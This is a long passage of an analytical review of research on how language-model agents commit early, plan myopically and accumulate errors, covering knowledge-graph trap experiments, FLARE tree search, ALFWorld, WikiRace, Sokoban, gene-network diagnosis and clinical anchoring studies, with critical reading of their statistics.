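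In *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026), a model answered a walk-or-drive question 210 times across ten conditions. The right answer was to drive, but the model chose walking 194 times and driving ten times, and letting it reason first barely helped. At least 85% of the sampled answers were wrong in every condition, so a majority vote would have failed in all ten.

Thoria and colleagues suggest combining agreement between samples with signs of uncertainty within one sample. They tried this with three models on a science test, taking 15 samples per question. Agreement alone scored about 0.78 at predicting failure, and uncertainty alone about 0.42. Combining them added 0.026 for the model they had classified as committed, and 0.035 and 0.045 for the two they had classified as persistently uncertain. These gains are too small and uncertain to rank the models, but the committed model should have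 gained the most if agreement had missed most of its failures. Each model's failures probably include both committed and persistently uncertain ones.

### Similarity between an agent's runs

An agent can settle on a course of action as well as an answer. In *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, Mehta and Datta looked for this by running Llama-3.1-70B ten times on each of 100 questions that required it to search for documents. At the fourth step of each run, they recorded the model's hidden state, the list of numbers that represents the text so far inside the model. For each question, they then compared how similar these states were across the ten runs with how much the number of steps varied.

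Runs of the same question varied less when their hidden states were more similar, with a correlation of −0.35, which accounts for about 12% of the variation. Much of the link comes from what the agent read, since runs that retrieve the same documents tend to have similar hidden states and take similar courses. Overlap in the retrieved text correlated more strongly with variability (−0.63), and after the researchers allowed for it, the hidden states explained no detectable further variation. The link was strong on easy questions (−0.57) and absent on hard ones (−0.02), where a warning would be most useful.

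Similarity did not separate right answers from wrong ones. It averaged 0.903 on questions that the agent usually got right and 0.932 on 21 questions where it consistently gave the same answer and was marked wrong. However, many of those 21 answers were probably correct. The figures for these groups fit the study's stricter marking, under which the agent got 23 questions wrong in all ten runs. In a later experiment with more lenient marking, the standard agent scored 92.3% on the same 100 questions. With that average, it could have scored 20% or less on at most nine of them.

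In that later experiment, Mehta and Datta told the agent at the third step to commit to a strategy. Its runs varied 28% less than when they added neutral text of the same length. Accuracy was 90.8% with the instruction, 90.2% with the neutral text and 92.3% with no addition, so there was no sign that settling sooner improved accuracy. Mehta and Datta never observed an agent rejecting a correction, and they do not claim to have measured premature commitment.

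### Preference switches before a move

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines how an agent settles on a single action. The agent, gpt-oss-20b, had to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small grid. It reasoned in writing before each move. The researchers made the model choose a direction at up to 80 points in each piece of reasoning. They define commitment as the point after which the preferred direction no longer changes.

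Across 1,276 decisions, the model's preferred direction changed an average of six times before the model committed to one. It typically committed about halfway through its reasoning. Even when the eventual move had a probability above 90%, the preference had an 8.9% chance of switching again.

The model rarely corrected its view of the grid when it made these switches. The researchers asked it six separate questions about nearby walls, the key and the door. Of 682 changes in the preferred direction, only 14 came with a change in whether an answer was correct. In 66 of the 161 switches from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. In three cases the agent walked into a wall that the model had correctly reported.

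The belief-action gap is the expected value that the agent loses by not taking the action that is best under its estimated beliefs and preferences. If moving up is worth 0.8 on those estimates and moving left is worth 0.5, choosing left gives a gap of 0.3. The average gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 afterwards, although the agent's position became harder to read from its hidden states. Reasoning seems to have made the agent's moves more consistent with its preferences without improving its representation of the grid. But those preferences are estimates, and the model used to estimate them predicted only 45% of the agent's moves after reasoning.

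Okcu and colleagues often overturned even a strong preference by adding one sentence stating that the second-choice move was correct. The preferred direction switched every time when the eventual move had a probability below 70%, and in 62.5% of cases when the probability was at least 95%. However, a bare assertion is a poor test of whether the agent would respond sensibly to evidence. The agent also saw no record of its earlier moves, so the study cannot show whether it would stick to a bad course over many steps.

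### How far ahead models plan

A model whose preferences keep changing may not have a plan at the start. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this by training probes, small networks meant to extract information about the rest of the text from a model's hidden states. In one of their 12 tasks, the model counted how often a digit appeared in a sequence and reported whether the total was odd or even. A probe identified the answer with a probability of 0.51 after the second-to-last digit, no better than chance, and 0.97 after the last digit.

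The probes predicted little of the coming text either. For a model trained on these tasks, a probe's top five guesses included the correct token more than half the time only for the next two tokens. On questions about common sense and general knowledge, the probes did find an early hint of the answer, but it was less accurate than the answer the model gave without reasoning.

The conference summary of *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* calls language models "mostly short-sighted". This refers to how much of the later text a probe can find in the hidden states, not to a preference for actions with early rewards. In the counting task, for example, the total could be odd or even until the last digit is counted, so even a perfect planner that counted digit by digit would produce the same probe result. A model can also plan further ahead than a probe of its hidden states would show at any one moment,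 by writing down a plan and following it.

The study never made a model choose between an early gain and a later loss. It makes it more plausible that step-by-step reasoning follows local scores, as Wang and colleagues assume, but does not test this. It also does not contradict the evidence that models carry internal signals of eventual success, because a model may have an internal signal that its approach is going well without representing the steps that remain.

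### What would make a commitment premature

A model can settle on an answer early without making an error. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) found that models often reached a stable answer early, and that stopping them at that point lowered accuracy only slightly. Scalena and colleagues also used their classifier to stop models early. On one mathematics test, a cautious version kept 98% of the accuracy of full reasoning and used 26% fewer reasoning tokens.

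Some studies call any wrong answer that becomes fixed early "premature". *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026) applies the term when a wrong multiple-choice option takes the lead by the midpoint of the reasoning and keeps it. This happened in 33.8% of the errors of one model that reads images. Correct answers may become fixed just as early, so the figure alone does not show that settling early caused the errors.

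In *DeepRewind*, Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues (2026) study agents that search the web and write reports. They measure the share of accepted conclusions that later evidence in the same run invalidates. For an agent based on GPT-4o, this share was 31.7%, rising to 46.4% when the agent started from the least plausible of five beliefs. The measure's weakness is that it counts only evidence the agent goes on to collect, so an agent that accepts a false conclusion and stops searching would score zero.

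A better measure would estimate how much an available check would have helped the agent. Researchers could save a run at the point where the agent settles and continue it many times. Some copies would carry on as before, and others would first make the check, such as looking up the departure time in the flight example. If 40% of the ordinary copies succeed and 75% of the checked ones do, the difference is 35 percentage points. Subtracting 5 points for the time the check takes would leave a loss of 30 points from settling without the check. A third group should make an equally long but irrelevant check, because extra text can change a run by itself.

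The comparison would also show whether the agent lacked the evidence or ignored it. If the check reveals the mistake and the checked copies still fail as often as the others, more searching would not have helped. The researchers can find the settling point in hindsight, since they already have the complete run. They need to restore the agent's surroundings along with its text, which is simple in a simulation but impossible once a real message has gone out. For an irreversible action, they therefore have to save the copy before the agent acts, even if the agent settled on the action much earlier.

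## Experiments with planted traps

Judging an early choice is easier when researchers already know every route through the environment. Wang and colleagues used this advantage to test language model agents on knowledge graphs, which are databases that record facts as links between things. The agent starts at the topic of a question and follows one link at a time towards the answer. Suppose the question is "What is the currency of the country where the architect of the Sydney Opera House was born?" Part of the graph might look like this:

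```
Sydney Opera House --architect--> Jørn Utzon --born in--> Denmark --currency--> krone
Sydney Opera House --country----> Australia --currency--> Australian dollar
```

The agent should follow the architect link. The country link looks promising because the question is about a country, but it leads to the wrong currency.

The real questions came from WebQSP, ComplexWebQuestions and GrailQA. The answer is usually one or two links from the topic in WebQSP and two to four in ComplexWebQuestions. GrailQA has more varied questions that combine several relations. For each question, the researchers gave the agent a part of the graph that contained at least one valid path to the answer, so missing facts could not cause a failure.

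### How the researchers identified traps

Wang and colleagues looked for traps among the graph's existing links before any agent ran, and added nothing to the graph to create one. For each question, they listed every possible first step and computed the local score that step-by-step agents follow. They then used the full graph to check whether the agent could still reach the answer after that step and how far away it would be.

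A myopic trap is a first step that ranks among the best by local score but leads to a much worse position than some alternative. The researchers also required each question to have at least one other first step from which the agent could reach the answer. This ruled out impossible questions as a cause of failure, so they could compare runs that began with a trap to runs that began with a good step.

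A "much worse position" can be a dead end or just a much longer route. If the graph in the example has a link from Australia back to the Opera House, the agent can still reach the krone, but it takes five steps instead of three. Without a route back, Australia is a dead end. The trap rate counts both cases, although Wang and colleagues describe early errors as irreversible.

### Four ways to choose a link

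The four strategies the researchers compared included single-step choice, which follows the link with the highest local score, and beam search with a width of eight, which follows the path with the highest total score. A third, lookahead, simulates two steps for each candidate link, choosing the second step greedily, and adds up the scores.

The fourth strategy is FLARE, which uses Monte Carlo tree search. Before each real step, it works as follows:

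1. A language model proposes up to eight links worth considering.
2. FLARE simulates 16 paths of up to three steps, favouring links that have done well so far and links it has rarely tried.
3. A language model scores each path as a whole by comparing it with others. If a path closely resembles one that already has a score, FLARE reuses that score.
4. FLARE averages the score into the value of every step on the path, so a bad ending lowers the value of the first link.
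5. The agent follows the link with the highest average value, then plans again from its new position.

In the Opera House example, a simulated path through Australia ends at the Australian dollar. A model given the whole path can detect that the path skips the architect, which is harder to detect from the country link alone.

The researchers built each strategy into two existing agent programs, Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph, and ran them with four models: Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. The table gives averages over the three question sets. An error is the first step that takes the agent off every shortest path, and recovery means reaching the right answer afterward.

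| Strategy | Trap at first step | Mean step of first error | Recovery after first error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step choice | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 71.5% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 74.7% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 77.6% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 83.2% |

### Why beam search took more traps

Wang and colleagues attribute the high trap rate of beam search to its use of accumulated local scores. Suppose the architect link scores 0.6 and the "born in" link after it scores 0.3, while the country link scores 0.5 and the currency link after it scores 0.9. Single-step choice takes the architect link, which is on the good path. Beam search compares the totals of 0.9 and 1.4 and chooses the path through Australia. Here beam search keeps the good path but ranks it too low, whereas in Wang and colleagues' proof the search drops that path.

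Beam search took more traps but was still more accurate than single-step choice in all 24 combinations of question collection, agent program and model. Its higher recovery rate suggests that this is because it can switch to another path it has kept. Switching is easy in a stored graph because following a link has no lasting effects.

### Reading the trap rates

The trap rates and the accuracy figures probably describe different sets of questions. On GrailQA, single-step choice took a trap 58.7% of the time and recovered from 4.8% of its first errors. Every trap is also an error. If these rates applied to all the questions, accuracy could be at most

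41.3% + 58.7% × 0.048 = 44.1%.

Yet the lowest accuracy the researchers report for single-step choice on GrailQA is 71.7%. The most likely explanation is that they measured the trap rate only on questions where they had found a trap, and those questions were harder than the rest. The 55.6% in the table therefore doesn't estimate how often an agent starts badly on an ordinary question.

The timing of the first error is also hard to interpret. On WebQSP, FLARE made its first error at step 3.2 on average, although most answers are only one or two links away. An agent on a shortest path would normally have finished by then. In some of these late errors, the agent may have reached the answer and kept going rather than chosen the wrong route.

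### Were the errors dead ends?

FLARE recovered from 29.7% of its first errors, so at least that share was repairable. Single-step choice recovered from only 5.4%, but the share of its first errors that were repairable could be much higher, because an agent may fail to take a route back that exists.

The difference between the two rates doesn't prove that FLARE recovers better, because each strategy made its own errors and FLARE may have avoided the worst ones. If it rarely goes to Australia, its remaining errors could be small detours that any strategy would recover from. A fair comparison of recovery has to start every strategy from the same wrong step.

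Wang and colleagues also read 50 failed runs for each combination of strategy and question collection and sorted them by hand into four types. For single-step choice and beam search, the most common type was an early step that looked good but made success impossible or much less likely. Under FLARE, a larger share of failures came from looping or stopping too soon. Dead ends made up a smaller share of failures for the strategies that looked ahead.

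These shares need careful interpretation because when a strategy makes fewer errors of one type, the other types become a larger share of the remaining errors, even if they are no more frequent. The types also overlap, since an attractive early step that removes every route to the answer is also a dead end. The review does support the conclusion that in many of FLARE's remaining failures, the agent stopped when it could have continued, or kept moving without making progress.

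### How much FLARE contributed

FLARE had the highest accuracy in all 24 combinations. The smallest Llama model with FLARE beat GPT-4o with single-step choice in five of six comparisons and trailed it by 0.1 points in the sixth. This is strong evidence that, at least on these questions, how an agent chooses its steps can matter as much as the size of its model.

It is less clear which part of FLARE produces the improvement. Compared with the lookahead strategy, FLARE simulates one more step, tries several continuations of each link, and has a language model judge whole paths instead of adding up local scores. The published tests that remove parts of FLARE cover the proposal of eight links and the reuse of old scores, but not these differences. A better judge could account for much of the improvement even without a longer horizon.

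The WebQSP results give some support to that explanation. A two-step simulation can reach most answers there, yet lookahead still took a trap 18.9% of the time. In most of those cases the answer was probably within range, and the agent either scored the paths badly or picked the wrong second link in its simulation, errors that looking further ahead would not fix.

FLARE also depends on a local judgement, because a language model chooses the eight links that the search will consider. If the right link is not among them, no simulation can find it. A narrow beam has the same weakness. The selection still improved results. With the smallest Llama model in Think-on-Graph, FLARE used about 21,000 tokens and answered 74.9% of questions correctly. Without the selection, it used 15,000 tokens and scored 69.5%, little better than the 68.4% for ordinary lookahead. It then needed about 61,000 tokens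 to match the accuracy it had with the selection.

Reusing scores mainly reduced FLARE's token use. Without reuse, FLARE reached almost the same accuracy but used 34,000 tokens. Beam search and lookahead also improved with larger token budgets, but they levelled off well below FLARE's accuracy. Single-step choice used the fewest tokens and gained almost nothing from a larger budget.

On ComplexWebQuestions, switching to a better agent program helped about as much as adding FLARE. Single-step choice averaged 51.9% in Think-on-Graph, and adding FLARE raised this to 66.2%. Single-step choice in Plan-on-Graph, which breaks questions into parts and corrects itself, averaged 67.7%. On the other two datasets, FLARE helped more than the change of program.

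FLARE's measured gain also depends on the baseline. In Plan-on-Graph with GPT-4o, FLARE scored 78.8% on ComplexWebQuestions, 10.2 points above single-step choice but only 3.8 points above the 75.0% that Wang and colleagues list as Plan-on-Graph's previously published result. The published result may come from a different model and a different part of the graph, so neither difference is an exact measure of what FLARE adds.

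### Household tasks

Wang and colleagues also tested FLARE in ALFWorld, a text game in which an agent does chores in a simulated home, such as cooling an apple and putting it on the countertop. They used GPT-4o mini and 200 tasks. A ReAct agent completed 61.3% of the tasks, beam search 66.7%, another form of Monte Carlo tree search 73.5%, and FLARE 77.8%.

The paper lists 77.4% for a policy trained by reinforcement learning that reasons in writing but does no explicit search, yet it concludes that coherent behaviour over long tasks requires explicit planning. The 0.4-point difference between this policy and FLARE is less than one task in 200. At the 95% level, the margin of error is about 6 points on each figure and about 8 points on the difference if the runs were independent. The test therefore supports FLARE's advantage over plain ReAct, but not over the trained policy.

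The two agents may not have used the same base model either. The description of the ALFWorld experiments names only GPT-4o mini, whose weights OpenAI has not released, so the trained policy was probably a different model. If so, the comparison mixes the effect of training with the effect of the model, and it can't show which method would perform better with the same base model.

Other trained agents have done much better. *Unleashing Embodied Task Planning Ability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reported 97.78% on ALFWorld half a year before Wang and colleagues published their results. In *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026), a trained agent reached 94.0% and did almost as well in rooms it had never seen. In *Depth Before Breadth*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, to 96.1%. Without this training, the same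 model completed only 31.2% of the tasks in the ReAct loop.

With the training method that Du and colleagues used, an agent can learn about later consequences in advance. The model starts from a partly completed task, tries several short sequences of actions, and then tries several continuations from each position it reaches. If continuations succeed 75% of the time from one position and 25% from another, and equally many attempts reached each, the average is 50%, so training makes the steps towards the better position more likely and those towards the worse one less likely. The early steps get credit for what happens afterwards, and the finished agent doesn't need to simulate anything before it acts. The method needs a successful example of each training task to begin with.

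Small differences in scores between papers mean little. Du and colleagues list 48.0% for GPT-4o without training, while Wang and colleagues got 61.3% from the smaller GPT-4o mini, so the prompts or rules must have differed. Even so, scores of 94% and above make it unlikely that an agent must search explicitly at every step. Lookahead may still be better when nobody can train the model, or when the task is unlike anything in its training.

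### Dead ends in a simulated kitchen

Wang and colleagues state that some plausible actions in ALFWorld lead to irreversible dead ends, and they recorded the step at which each run first became impossible to complete. Under the game's rules, however, most such losses seem less severe. According to *PACE*, the agent can often retrieve a misplaced object and move it elsewhere, but each extra command counts against a step limit. *Fact-Augmented Lookahead Planning for LLM Agents* (2025) likewise describes episodes that end only when the agent succeeds or runs out of steps.

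An agent that needs five more steps and has three left is strictly at a dead end, but only because of the step limit. Such a run is poor evidence about actions that destroy something, such as deleting a file without a backup. To separate the two kinds of dead end, researchers could give each failed run extra steps and count how many then succeed.

A low score in ALFWorld can also have little to do with planning. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) tested Gemma-4-26B, a newer open model. In the ReAct loop, it completed 95.8% of the simplest tasks, which only involve moving an object, but none that involve cleaning, heating, cooling or examining one, even over five attempts. An agent that sometimes took a bad first step would probably have completed a few of these, so it seems more likely that the model lacked the knowledge to carry out these actions. Giving it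 predicted paths raised its overall score from 20.1% to 65.7%, but it may have learned how the game works from those paths as well as using them to look ahead.

### Newer models in a larger graph

The models in the knowledge-graph experiments date from 2024 and are weak by current standards. The closest test of newer ones is a game in which the player travels from one Wikipedia page to another by clicking links. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (Ziomek, Bankes and colleagues, 2026) gave models 30 clicks to reach the target. It used 549,232 pages and excluded any that would have stopped a player from getting from any page to any other, so only the click limit can create dead ends.

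When the target was three or four clicks away, the best models, Gemini 3.1 and GPT-5, won 96.0% and 92.5% of games. When it was seven or eight clicks away, they won 29.0% and 15.0%. Newer models have since replaced both, so these rates are probably out of date.

Ziomek and colleagues read 18 games each by Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 and found that the models often moved first to a broad page with many links, such as the one for France, rather than simply clicking the link that looked most like the target. Gemini 3 described this strategy in 72% of its games and Claude Opus 4.5 in 94%. Such a move can take the player away from the target's subject at first, which a player choosing each link by similarity alone would rarely do. The researchers did not measure how often the first click was a trap, however, so their study provides no newer figure to compare with the 55.6%.

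To test whether a model could learn a perfect local score, they also rewarded Qwen2.5-7B whenever it picked the link with the shortest remaining route to the target. As with optimal action values, a player who always followed this score would need no lookahead. After training, the model's success rate rose from 22.5% to 67.5% on easy games but only from 1.3% to 4.6% on medium games, and it still won none of the hard ones. The model couldn't learn to estimate the score over long distances.

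In most failures, the model returned to pages it had already visited. Gemini 3 revisited a page in 13% of easy games and still won 62% of those. It revisited a page in 86% of hard games and won only about 10% of those. Loops and losing are linked partly because a lost game always lasts 30 clicks, which gives the model more chances to revisit a page. But the models often wrote that they were in a loop and then continued it, which counts as settling because other links were still available.

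In one hard game, Gemini 3 had to reach the page for Rojhuwas, a village in India. From the eighth click to the last, it mostly moved back and forth between the pages for Rewari district and Bawal, the smaller area that contains the village. On the Rewari page it reasoned that Bawal was the page most likely to link to the village, and on the Bawal page it reasoned the same about Rewari. At every step, the software gave it a new prompt that listed the pages it had visited but left out its earlier reasoning. It could replan after each click, as FLARE does, but it kept reaching the same two conclusions.

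## Short sight, faulty execution or fixed belief

Gemini 3 may have gone back and forth between Rewari and Bawal because it looked too few clicks ahead, because it lost track of what it had tried, or because it was wrong about where the link would be. An agent asked to fix a slow website can fail in the same ways. It may restart the server to restore speed at once, even though this wipes the log that would have revealed the cause. It may have the right plan but edit line 241 of a file instead of line 214. Or it may decide that the database is at fault and keep adjusting it after timings show that the images load slowly.

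The website stays slow in every case, so researchers can't distinguish short sight, faulty execution and fixed belief by the final score alone. They can identify the cause by giving the agent one missing piece of information at a time. A short-sighted agent should do better when it sees the true consequences of each option, as agents did in the knowledge-graph tests when they simulated two steps. Faulty execution should persist even when the agent has a correct plan, and get worse as the task gets longer. An agent with a fixed belief may look far ahead and carry out every step properly, but misunderstand the situation. It should improve when someone points out the observation that contradicts its belief.

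### When the researchers supply the plan

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) removed planning from the task in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to common five-letter words. Each turn named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. If "apple" is 12 and "grape" is −5, the totals after those two turns are 12 and 7. The model has nothing to decide, and it can always recover from a mistake by adding up the words again.

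All but the two smallest models got the first turn right almost every time. Yet Qwen3-32B, the best of the group, got through 15 turns without a mistake in fewer than half of its runs. Some decline is simple arithmetic. If a model gets each turn right with probability p, the number of turns it can complete without a mistake half the time is

H = ln 0.5 / ln p.

H is about 69 turns for p = 0.99 and 693 for p = 0.999. An H of 15 corresponds to a p of about 0.955. But the accuracy of individual turns fell as the run went on.

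This could happen because the text gets longer or because it fills up with the model's own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues separated these explanations by rewriting the history with a chosen share of wrong totals. They scored each turn by whether the model added the right amount to the previous total, so an inherited error didn't count against it. With an error-free history, models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100, while smaller models had become less accurate. With errors in the history, accuracy fell in the large models too, and fell further as the share of errors rose.

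Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. It could explain part of the drop in accuracy when models had to continue from a wrong beginning, because earlier errors also did harm in the running-total task, which involves no choice of approach.

Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering had about the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier total was wrong. This may be because their written reasoning didn't refer back to earlier answers. Ordinary models that followed an instruction to think step by step still did worse after errors, so writing out the steps doesn't by itself explain the difference.

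Sinha and colleagues also tried two remedies. Keeping only the most recent turns in the context helped considerably, although this suits a task where only the latest total matters. When asked to recheck their totals, Gemma 3 models improved at first but then ran out of context space, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic errors.

Evidence from real agent tasks is weaker. Sinha and colleagues estimate from notes on failed runs that something like self-conditioning occurs in about 20% of failures on GAIA (a test for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48% on ALFWorld. They counted some agents that misjudged their progress or blamed the wrong cause for a problem. Those agents may have had a fixed belief, so the percentages are not a measure of faulty execution alone.

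### Miscounting in a corridor

*SokoBench* (Monti, Nicolini and colleagues, 2026) reduces Sokoban to a corridor one square wide and 5 to 100 squares long, with the player at one end, the target at the other and a single box between them. The corridors contain no dead ends. A greedy player who always steps towards the target would solve every one, so short sight can't explain a failure.

DeepSeek R1, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss-120B had to write out the whole solution without seeing the box move. Their accuracy fell sharply once a solution needed more than about 25 to 30 moves. The models usually went in the right direction but miscounted the squares. In long corridors they often repeated the same line of reasoning until they reached the token limit. A plan that was one move short counted as a failure, although an agent that could see the box after each push would just push again.

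Monti and colleagues then let GPT-5 mini describe each puzzle in a formal language and pass the description to a planning program, which helped only modestly. Badly formed descriptions caused only seven errors in 320 runs. In most of the failures, the description was well formed but gave the wrong corridor length, and the program perfectly solved the puzzle as described.

### Is there a limit at about 30 steps?

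Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, propose a general threshold for tasks in which one wrong step ruins the result. They tested 12 models on eight kinds of task. Accuracy was 78% on tasks of 10 steps, 34% at 30 steps and below 10% at 50. If the chance of an error were the same at every step, accuracy would have fallen only to 47% at 30 steps and 29% at 50, so errors must become more frequent as a task goes on.

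Their formula allows for this. In simpler notation, the chance of completing m steps correctly is at most

exp(−am − bm(m + 1)/2),

where a is a basic error rate and b is the amount by which it grows with each step. Treating the limit as an equality and fitting it to the results for 10 and 30 steps gives an error rate of about 2% at the first step and 5% at the thirtieth. The formula then predicts an accuracy of 9.5% at 50 steps, which agrees with the result, and 50% at about 22 steps. Guo and colleagues define the threshold as the point where accuracy falls to 50%, and put it between 19 and 31 steps in their main tests.

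The researchers also considered whether models could track the steps but preferred to keep their reasoning short. If so, extra training should have raised accuracy by at least 5 percentage points, and telling the models to reason for longer should have raised it by more than 10. The actual gains were 0.9 and 0.8 points. Letting models use a tool for the computation made a much larger difference. Accuracy was 76% to 94% with the tool and 17% to 42% without it.

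Guo and colleagues conclude that the models' architecture sets a hard limit, but this is hard to reconcile with another result from Sinha and colleagues. When asked to add up a whole list of words in one turn, GPT-5 could handle 2,176 words with at least 80% accuracy, and Claude Sonnet 4 could handle 432. Addition is easier because a model can group the numbers in any order, while each move in a puzzle depends on the exact position before it. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of matrix multiplications, where order matters, and written reasoning again made much longer chains possible. The threshold of 19 to 31 steps more plausibly describes the models and tasks that Guo and colleagues tested than a limit on all language models.

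### How often agents enter real dead ends

None of these experiments measures how often an agent makes a legal move that leaves the task impossible to complete. Kumar and Cohen come closer, using one-box Sokoban puzzles that contain dead ends. With a plain prompt, only 1% of DeepSeek V3's plans were fully legal. After the researchers added corrections of single steps to the prompt, 46% were legal and 20% reached the goal. So at most 26% of all plans were legal and entered a dead end, and the true share may be lower because some legal plans may have just stopped before the goal. An illegal plan could also have entered a dead end before its first illegal move.

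Kumar and Cohen also report a direct measurement, in which the share of legal plans that entered an unsolvable position fell from 50% to 10% as they added corrections. But they attribute this result to a set of puzzles they describe as having no boxes and only reversible moves. If the goal in such a puzzle is reachable at the start, it stays reachable after every move, so the figure can't be used as it stands.

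Their clearest evidence for faulty execution comes from a block-stacking task. The prompt already described a strategy for choosing moves, and the corrections added only which moves were legal. With these corrections, success rose from 48% to 66%. In the other tasks, some corrections also identified the best move.

*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miró López-Feliu et al., 2026) checked every action in 1,800 runs against a formal task model hidden from the agents. The tasks included stacking blocks, delivering packages and assigning patients to hospital beds. When GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and their smaller versions wrote complete plans in advance, 89% of the failed plans for solvable tasks contained an illegal action. Only 2.5% to 9% of all plans were legal but missed the goal, depending on the prompting method.

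Even those few may not have entered a dead end. Three of the five kinds of task were stacking blocks, carrying balls between rooms and delivering packages. In the solvable versions of these three, an agent can undo any legal action, for instance by unstacking a block or driving a truck back. The results are strong evidence that these models failed at execution, but they can't show how often agents enter dead ends in tasks where dead ends are common.

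The same models did worse when they acted step by step. The best success rate fell from 77.5% to 40%, even though an agent could have written a full plan first and then carried it out. Agents checked the current state before only 7.3% of their actions. The researchers ended a run after any illegal action, whereas ordinary software would often return an error message and let the agent try again.

An agent in a dead end also has to realize that it should stop. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues included tasks that were impossible from the start, and the models recognized this in 32 of 360 runs, or 8.9%. They called a solvable task impossible only once in 1,440 runs. All four models are old and don't use extended reasoning, so newer ones may do much better.

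### Evidence that does not change the diagnosis

Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, studied agents that investigate a fault before naming its cause. They simulated networks of 20 invented genes that control three visible traits. In each network they locked one gene at high or low activity, or left an external signal permanently on. The agent could raise, lower or block genes, switch on signals and observe the traits. It had to submit a diagnosis before it could try a repair.

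The agents were better at repairing the networks than at diagnosing their faults. Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 both repaired all 20 networks of medium difficulty, but Opus got only 55% of the diagnoses right and Sonnet 35%. An agent can compensate for a fault by changing a different gene further along the chain, so a successful repair doesn't show that the agent found the cause.

Because Gogleva and colleagues knew the rules of each network, they could work out which experiments would distinguish the true fault from other faults with the same symptoms. In 43 networks, such experiments existed for at least one rival explanation. The agent ran at least one of them before its diagnosis in 91% of the sessions on these networks, but it was right in only 30% of those sessions. Agents typically ran 16 more experiments after first seeing the distinguishing evidence, so lack of time doesn't explain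 the wrong diagnoses.

In one session, the agent tested gene G008 in three ways. Each result fitted the true fault better than a fault in G008. The agent ran another 14 experiments and then named G008 as the faulty gene, but its repair still worked.

To find where the reasoning broke down, Gogleva and colleagues gave seven models evidence from recorded sessions and varied how much help came with it:

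| What the model received | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|
| One experiment, two possible causes and what each predicts | 0.97–1.00 |
| The same, plus a current hypothesis that the result contradicts | 0.94–1.00 |
| The full record, two possible causes and what each predicts | 0.88–1.00 |
| The full record and two possible causes | 0.51–0.74 |
| The full record only | 0.37–0.77 |

The models could find the decisive experiment in a long record, and they readily gave up a contradicted hypothesis. Their accuracy dropped when they had to work out themselves what each cause predicted. The weakest model did no better than guessing, which would be right about half the time with two causes to choose from.

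A broken lamp illustrates the missing step. Suppose either the bulb or the socket is faulty, and the bulb lights up in another lamp. This rules out the bulb, but only for an agent that has worked out that a faulty bulb would have stayed dark there too. An agent that skips this step can record the result correctly and still blame the bulb.

Gogleva and colleagues therefore argue that a wrong diagnosis can survive because the agent never notices the contradiction, which is a more specific explanation than stubbornness. The models even switched hypotheses too readily in 5 to 13 of 43 cases where the result couldn't distinguish the two causes. However, the researchers had assigned those hypotheses, and a model might defend a diagnosis more strongly if it had reached it through 20 experiments of its own.

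Agents that had both raised and lowered the activity of the causal gene were right 71% of the time, compared with 4% for those that had changed it in only one direction. Testing in both directions may make the evidence easier to interpret. But an agent that already suspects the right gene is also more likely to test it thoroughly, so the difference doesn't show how much testing in both directions itself helps.

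### First diagnoses in medicine

Doctors call holding on to a first impression "anchoring". *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues, 2026) looked for it in 32 models working on 20 difficult blood cancer cases. Each case had three rounds, from the first appointment to long-term treatment. In each round, the models had to request test results one at a time and then give a diagnosis.

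Of the 323 first diagnoses that were not fully correct, 212 (65.6%) were still not fully correct in the last round. Braitsch and colleagues interpret this as pronounced anchoring, but the result should be compared with what happened after a correct first diagnosis. Only 151 of those 307 cases (49.2%) were correct at the end, compared with 34.4% of the cases that started with a diagnosis that was not fully correct. Some of that 15-point gap would exist without any anchoring, because a model is likely to get a hard case wrong in both the first and last rounds.

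The standard also rose between rounds. A model that correctly named the type of cancer at first could lose marks later for leaving out its genetic subtype, which explains most of the apparent deterioration. Models also differed widely in how often they corrected themselves. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its wrong or incomplete first diagnoses, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

The tests that models requested are better evidence that they stopped too soon. The models obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 26% in the last, when the genetic results needed to choose a treatment became available. Models that obtained more information were generally more accurate, but better models may simply ask for more, so this doesn't establish that the missing results would have corrected a particular diagnosis. Braitsch and colleagues could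 test this by giving the unrequested results to a copy of the model just before its final answer.

### Early guesses in conversation

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues found that models rely too heavily on their early guesses when users reveal a task piece by piece. They attribute the lower performance in this setting to some loss of ability and a much larger loss of reliability, meaning that results vary more between attempts at the same task. A model that sometimes succeeds with the same pieces of information is evidently able to do the task, but its result may depend on which guess it makes early on.

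That could be a fixed belief about what the user wants or self-conditioning on a bad draft. Deleting the model's earlier replies while keeping the user's messages would help distinguish the two. If performance recovers, the earlier replies were causing the problem. If the model makes the same wrong assumption again, it is misinterpreting the user's messages. Morosini and colleagues cite one study in which omitting all of the model's replies sometimes did not harm the conversation, and another in which models could often correct an error when given its location.

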